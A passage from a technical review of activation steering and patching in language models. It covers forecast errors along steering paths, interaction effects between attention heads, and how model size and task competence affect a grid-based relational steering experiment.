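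An intermediate answer can appear and then disappear along a straight path, even when the logits change linearly, so a sequence of intermediate answers doesn't by itself require a curved path.

The theory also implies that cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rises with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. Doubling a small strength therefore makes the increase about four times as large. This is because training has already minimized cross-entropy in a fully trained model, so a tiny push in either direction has only a second-order effect.

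In a real transformer, very strong steering makes the output stop depending on the prompt, because rescaling keeps only the direction of the state, and that direction approaches the steering vector's. This could explain the drift to 50% that Bigelow and colleagues saw. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half their questions and "No" to the other half, so a model that ignored the question would match the persona half the time on average. A path between paired prompts avoids this problem as long as it stops at the clean state.

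Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models. For each of 12 prompts, they sampled 32 completions at every steering strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. How often the concept appeared mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased, with exceptions where punctuation displaced other words. As expected, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength.

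The proofs assume that each concept has its own set of words, as happiness might. Links between items don't fit this assumption, because a word can be the right answer under one configuration and wrong under another.

### When a straight-line forecast fails

Garg and Beck (2026) measured departures from a straight line directly in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences, without changing the correct answer. One science question began "George wnats to wram his hndas". The model still answered some damaged prompts correctly (repaired cases) but not others (failed cases).

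For each prompt, they started from the last token's clean state and moved it toward the damaged one, with displacement e. At α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, they compared the true change in the answer's logit with a forecast from the slope at the start. The two are related by

change(α) ≈ α ∇gᵀe + ½α² eᵀHe

The first term is the forecast. The gradient ∇g gives the rate at which the logit g changes as each component of the state changes. The second term corrects for changes in this rate along the way, which the matrix H of second derivatives describes.

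Suppose ∇gᵀe is −1 and eᵀHe is −6. At α = 0.25, the forecast is −0.25 and the true change is −0.44, an error of 0.19. At α = 1, which is four times as far, the forecast is −1 and the true change is −4, so the error is 3, or 16 times as large.

A quarter of the way along the path, the forecasts were close for both groups, but the error in failed cases was already about twice that in repaired ones. The ratio was about four at the endpoint and six to eight at the final layer. Garg and Beck argue that the growing ratio points to curvature, since curvature scales with α².

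That argument doesn't quite work, because if both groups' errors grew as α², their ratio would be the same at every fraction. A ratio that doubles means that the errors in failed cases don't follow even a quadratic curve, as would happen if the path crossed a boundary partway. It could also mean that failed cases have longer displacements and so travel further into a region where the response is nonlinear.

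Part of the difference follows from how the groups are defined. In a failed case, another answer has a higher logit than the right one, so the right answer's logit has usually fallen further. If one curve has the same shape as another but is four times as tall, its error is also four times as large. Dividing each curve's error by its total change would allow their shapes to be compared regardless of size.

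Forecasts based on the starting slope are probably least accurate when the path begins in a stable region. Suppose a logit gap rises by about 14 as α goes from 0 to 1, following the steep S-curve 14 / (1 + e^(−12(α − 0.5))). Extrapolating from the slope at the start gives a total change of 0.4, while the true change is 13.9. Attribution patching, a common shortcut that estimates the effects of patches from gradients instead of running them, relies on this kind of forecast. It could therefore miss a state that controls the answer because the state begins on a flat stretch of the curve.

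Training can change how a model responds to damaged input. Garg and Beck fine-tuned a small transformer on number sequences with half the entries damaged. Afterward, it still got half its answers right with 90% of the entries damaged, up from 40% before, and its response to damage was closer to linear. The two changes occurred together, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

Steering between relational configurations is meant to change the answer, so a changed answer is not a failure. But a straight-line forecast may be least accurate for the pairs on which steering succeeds.

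### Why the rest of the model matters

The response to a patch also depends on the states the experimenter leaves alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this by comparing four runs: the clean prompt, the corrupt prompt, the corrupt prompt with one clean component, and the clean prompt with one corrupt component. If Y is the logit gap,

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupt, clean part) − Y(clean, corrupt part) + Y(corrupt)

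The interaction is zero when the component contributes the same amount in both settings.

A head's effect often depends on whether the rest of the model is running on the clean or the corrupt prompt. In GPT-2 Small, one attention head in layer 9 helps choose "Mary" in sentences like the earlier one about John giving a bag to Mary. Restoring its clean output in a corrupt run raised the gap by 2.575, but removing it from a clean run lowered the gap by only 0.294. The interaction was −2.281, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret as backup, with the rest of the model making up for most of the loss. A head in layer 5 showed the opposite pattern. Restoring it alone raised the gap by 0.020, while removing it lowered the gap by 1.082, because its output is useful only when other heads are also working from the clean prompt.

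The interaction can be written as

interaction = δₘᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δₘ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupt outputs, δ_B is the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation. If that computation were a straight-line function of the residual stream, the interaction would vanish.

The formula also explains why the interaction grows with distance. Suppose the gap is 4p + 2q + 3pq, where p is how much of the clean component the patch restores and q is 0 when the rest of the model is corrupt and 1 when it is clean. Restoring the whole component adds 4 in the corrupt setting and 7 in the clean one, so the interaction is 3. Restoring half adds 2 and 3.5, so the interaction is 1.5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six heads step by step and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion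 to the distance. The forecast error in Garg and Beck's experiment grows faster, with α², because the same displacement appears twice in its second-order term.

The interaction stays small when the prompts are similar. When the corrupt prompt only swapped the names, the two ways of patching ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.919, compared with 0.509 when it used entirely different names. Paired relational prompts resemble the swap, which is an advantage. But the swap also hid several heads that matter for the task, because their contribution consists almost entirely of interaction.

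Patching many components at once adds interactions among them. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task with corrupt ones lowered the gap by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads widen the gap when the circuit is intact, but shift the output toward the wrong name when it isn't.

In the grid experiment, the patch comes so early that the unpatched states should contribute little interaction, but the same path at a deeper layer could produce a different curve. Kobrosly moved the markers only within the corrupt prompt. Moving them through the same states within the clean prompt would allow a comparison at every path fraction. If the two logit-gap curves stayed a constant distance apart, the markers' effect would not depend on the rest of the prompt.

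## Model size and task competence

Kobrosly also ran the grid experiment on the 8B model, where steering seemed to fail. But the 8B model couldn't do the task even without steering. It chose the right description on 8 of the 32 clean prompts and 8 of the 32 corrupt ones, as expected from guessing among four options. This result therefore doesn't show that relational steering needs a large model.

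The table compares the three models on the linear path. The last row is the combined probability of the all-off and all-on descriptions, averaged along the path.

| Measure | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean prompts, unsteered | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct on corrupt prompts, unsteered | 25% | 88% | 100% |
| Mean logit gap, unsteered | 0.029 | 9.164 | 14.609 |
| Behaviour recovery at the endpoint | 0.335 | 1.006 | 0.996 |
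| Geometry recovery at the endpoint | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.882 |
| Correlation between the two recoveries | 0.222 | 0.863 | 0.976 |
| Coupled score | 0.167 | 0.378 | 0.365 |
| Probability of the two uniform descriptions | 0.459 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

A gap of 0.029 changes the odds between two answers by only 3%. The two uniform descriptions are the easiest options to rule out, yet the 8B model gives them 46% of the probability, close to the 50% they would get from an even split. The model's problem is therefore more basic than confusing two similar maps. It may not connect the grid to the descriptions at all, or it may have trouble with the answer format.

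### Why the 8B recovery score is unreliable

The denominator of behaviour recovery, the clean gap minus the corrupt gap, is close to zero when the answer barely depends on the grid. Kobrosly's formula averages a separate ratio for each pair of prompts, so a few pairs with tiny denominators can dominate the result.

Four invented pairs show what can happen.

| Clean gap | Corrupt gap | Patched gap | Change from patch | Behaviour recovery |
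|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.28 | +0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | +0.04 | 2.00 |
| −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.02 | −0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.04 | −1.00 |

The average recovery is 0.32, close to the real score of 0.335, but the patch raises the gap in all four pairs. Two pairs have negative recovery only because the model favours the clean description slightly more on the corrupt prompt than on the clean one. Adding up the changes before dividing would give 0.48 / 0.35 = 1.37. A stray shift of 0.02 in the third patched gap would change that pair's recovery by 0.67, but by only about 0.001 if the denominator were 14.

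The real 8B scores look just as unstable. Random noise scored −0.339, almost exactly the negative of the linear path's 0.335. The shape-only path scored 0.531, although its score is within 0.001 of the linear path's in both larger models. The linear path's 8B score is therefore not evidence that steering partly worked or that it failed. The correlation of 0.222 has the same weakness, because one of the two curves it compares consists of these ratios.

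If patching the markers at layer 5 were exactly the same as retyping them, the patched run would reproduce the clean run, and even a guessing model would score 1. In practice, other tokens still contain corrupt information. Its effect is small compared with a gap of 9 or 14 but could easily exceed a gap of 0.03.

### Restored geometry without a correct answer

Geometry recovery is more stable because its denominator doesn't involve the answer. It is 0.922 in the 8B model, slightly higher than in either larger model. The patch therefore restored most of the measured arrangement in the 8B model, even though that model's answers were still no better than chance.

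One explanation is that the 8B model represents the map but can't use it to choose a description. Another is that geometry recovery measures something simpler than the map, such as the influence of nearby YES and NO tokens on the row and column labels. The random rotation partly supports the second explanation, because it restored 0.818 of the geometry in the 8B model without any information about the clean map. The clean arrangement added only 0.10 to that, compared with 0.15 in the 70B model and 0.31 in the 405B model.

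The coupled score doesn't protect against this problem. On the edge-dose path, the 8B model scored 0.214, higher than the 70B model (0.211) and the 405B model (0.181). A coupled score is therefore meaningful only for a model that can already do the task. For this reason, Kobrosly makes no steering claim for the 8B model.

### Separating size from competence

The only model that fails the grid task is also the smallest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of competence. The three models belong to one family and differ in several other ways.

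| Setting | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Relative depth of the patch at layer 5 | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| Layer where geometry was measured | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Relative depth of that layer | 63% | 44% | 28% |

Kobrosly also loaded the two larger models with 4-bit weights. Any of these differences could affect the comparison.

Even between the two competent models, the evidence that the larger one tracks more closely is mixed. The correlation on the linear path rises from 0.863 to 0.976, but the coupled score falls from 0.378 to 0.365. On the random Grassmann path, the correlation falls from 0.918 to 0.854. Kobrosly gives no confidence intervals for the correlations.

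A better test would vary the task's difficulty and keep the model fixed. One could shrink the grid or offer only two descriptions so that the 8B model answered reliably, then run the same paths. One could also enlarge the grid until the 405B model failed. Keeping only the eight clean prompts that the 8B model got right would not help, because random guessing should also get about eight right.

Smaller models respond to relational interventions on tasks they can do. Dai and colleagues shifted the answer scores between linked cities in Llama3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size and family. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replicated their interventions in models as small as 2 billion parameters. In the even smaller GPT-2 Small, restoring one name in an early layer brings back the answer "Mary". The grid result therefore doesn't establish a minimum size for relational steering.

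Some interventions become more effective as models grow. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position influenced the answer more in larger Qwen models. Feng and Steinhardt tested several sizes of Pythia and LLaMA on texts with three people and three countries. They rotated the binding IDs by one place and checked whether the answers moved with them. The edits worked better in larger models, and only the larger models showed binding IDs.

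Competence may explain part of that trend too. A model that guesses among three countries will match the shifted answers about a third of the time, whatever the edit does. Feng and Steinhardt also measured accuracy without an edit, so one could compare models of different sizes that do the original task equally well.

### Networks of one size

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) comes closer to separating the two factors. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch with the settings of GPT-2 Small, varying the training data but not the size. Each prompt shows a pattern of three tokens, and the network has to repeat the pattern with new tokens. For example, it should continue "sun tree" with "tree" after "cat dog dog", and with "sun" after "cat dog cat".

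To switch the pattern, Li and Webb averaged the third token's hidden states over many examples of each pattern, then added the difference between the two averages to that token's hidden state at every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network output the other pattern's answer.

| Training data | Solves new examples | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 examples | No | near 0% |
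| 100,000 examples | Yes | 100% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | Yes | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | Yes | 95% |
| Every token keeps one role | Yes | near 0% |

Networks of the same size can respond completely or hardly at all. Competence isn't enough either, since two kinds of network solve the task but rarely flip. If every token keeps one role, for example, a network can learn that "dog" always comes second in a pattern without comparing it with the other tokens. Changing the state that represents the comparison would then have no effect. With a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens, training well past the point of success eventually raised the flip rate sharply.

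On the grid, a model's ability to do the task should be closer to enough for steering to work, because the patch is so near the input that almost any method of solving the task would respond to it. With a patch at a deeper layer, or with states averaged over many prompts, success could depend more on how the model solves the task.

### Evidence from more models

Several larger studies show how reliable steering is across models, though none of them tests a path between two relational configurations.

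*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods it tested are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A task vector is a hidden state copied from a prompt with five examples into a prompt with none. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. The paper tested both on 11 word tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

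This table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

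These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters and less consistently in smaller ones. But the models also differ in training data and methods, so size may not be the cause. Da Silva and colleagues looked for explanations in the number of layers and attention heads, the width and other features, but found no clear pattern.

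Model size can have opposite effects on two directions of steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) changed the output language of seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. The method finds a direction that separates the hidden states of two languages and adds it during generation. This table shows, for six of the models, the share of outputs that were in the target language and not repetitive, across all the layers and strengths tested.

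| Model | Toward Chinese | Toward English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.147 | 0.462 |
| Llama 8B | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Qwen 2B | 0.288 | 0.518 |
| Qwen 9B | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Granite 8B | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.209 | 0.345 |

Steering toward Chinese succeeds much less often in Qwen 9B than in Qwen 2B, while steering toward English succeeds much more often. These success rates depend on the range of settings tested, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model is hard to steer. In all four models from 8B to 12B, steering gave complete control in both directions at some setting. In a 27B model, Srivastav tested only selected layers and found strong steering toward English but weaker steering toward Chinese. The best layers differed between models, so comparing sizes at one fixed layer number could be misleading.

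The effect of steering can vary much more between concepts than between model sizes. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, with no further gain after 2.8 billion parameters. Within a single model, Llama 8B, steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 for continents but typically by less than 0.01 for concepts related to odd and even numbers.

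Billa's predictor applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state and checks whether the top token is correct. In Gemma-2-2B, it was correct for 47 to 95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, depending on the type of question, but for at most 17% of those it got wrong. Billa suggests that the model may need to have the answer readable in this way to answer correctly. Part of the relationship is automatic, because the best layers for the test were among the last few, and at the very end the test's top token is the model's own answer.

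*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering vectors had less effect as model size increased.

Results from one model family may not apply to another. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, while four comparison vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.544, but three structured comparison vectors had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector had an effect of 0.175, so with only a random control, the target vector's effect would have looked specific to the target task.

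Average effects can also hide many failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved the average answer in the intended direction but moved 29 to 43% of individual answers the other way. The grid results for the two larger models don't have this problem, because recovery on the linear path varies little from prompt to prompt.

### Predicting whether steering will work

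In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The responses covered 150 concepts, such as using emojis or adopting the persona of a caring peer. Another language model judged whether each response was coherent and showed the concept. Success rates ranged from 11 to 23%, depending on the model and method. These rates are low partly because they include responses steered far too weakly or too strongly.

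Some concepts switched from too little steering to too much within a narrow range of strengths, while others changed gradually. How abruptly the response changes can therefore depend on the concept as well as the model.

Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from the first few generated tokens whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. It compares hidden states with and without steering at several layers. On concepts it hadn't seen in training, its macro-F1 was about 0.7, where 1 means perfect classification. More than 75% of the information it relied on came from the first two tokens. Using the classifier to choose which strengths to try achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

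Predicting the result saves generation steps when responses are long, but it would save little for a grid answer, which takes only one step to generate. Checking the model's accuracy and logit gaps on the unsteered prompts first is more useful.

### Sharp thresholds and matching curves

Janiak and colleagues found that outputs jump more sharply in larger models as a hidden state moves from one prompt to another. On the grid, behaviour and geometry recovery are more highly correlated in the 405B model than in the 70B model. These results are compatible because correlation measures how similar two curves are in shape, and two abrupt curves can be as similar as two gradual ones.

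The next table gives the correlation for some idealised curves, using the same 21 path fractions as the grid experiment.

| Behaviour recovery | Geometry recovery | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Rises steadily | 1.00 |
| Jumps at 0.5 | Jumps at 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Jumps at 0.5 | Jumps at 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Rises steadily | Jumps at 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Jumps at 0.4 | Jumps at 0.6 | 0.68 |

Two curves that change abruptly at the same point are perfectly correlated. The 70B model's correlation of 0.863 could even come from one curve that rises steadily and another that jumps.

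Kobrosly describes both recovery curves for the 70B model's linear path as smooth, but, as in the persona experiments, averaging over prompts can hide jumps for individual prompts. Suppose each prompt's answer jumps at a different point, with the jumps spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 of the way along the path. Suppose the geometry jumps over the same range but in the opposite order, so the prompt whose answer changes first is the one whose geometry changes last. The two average curves would be identical, with a correlation of 1, even though the answer and the geometry changed at different points for nearly every prompt.

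The coupled score would partly reveal this mismatch because it multiplies each prompt's two recoveries. It would be 0.4, compared with 0.5 if each prompt's two jumps coincided. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt would be a more direct check, and the released results should allow it.

Janiak and colleagues measured the trend in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, while the grid task gives usable results only in models with 70 and 405 billion.
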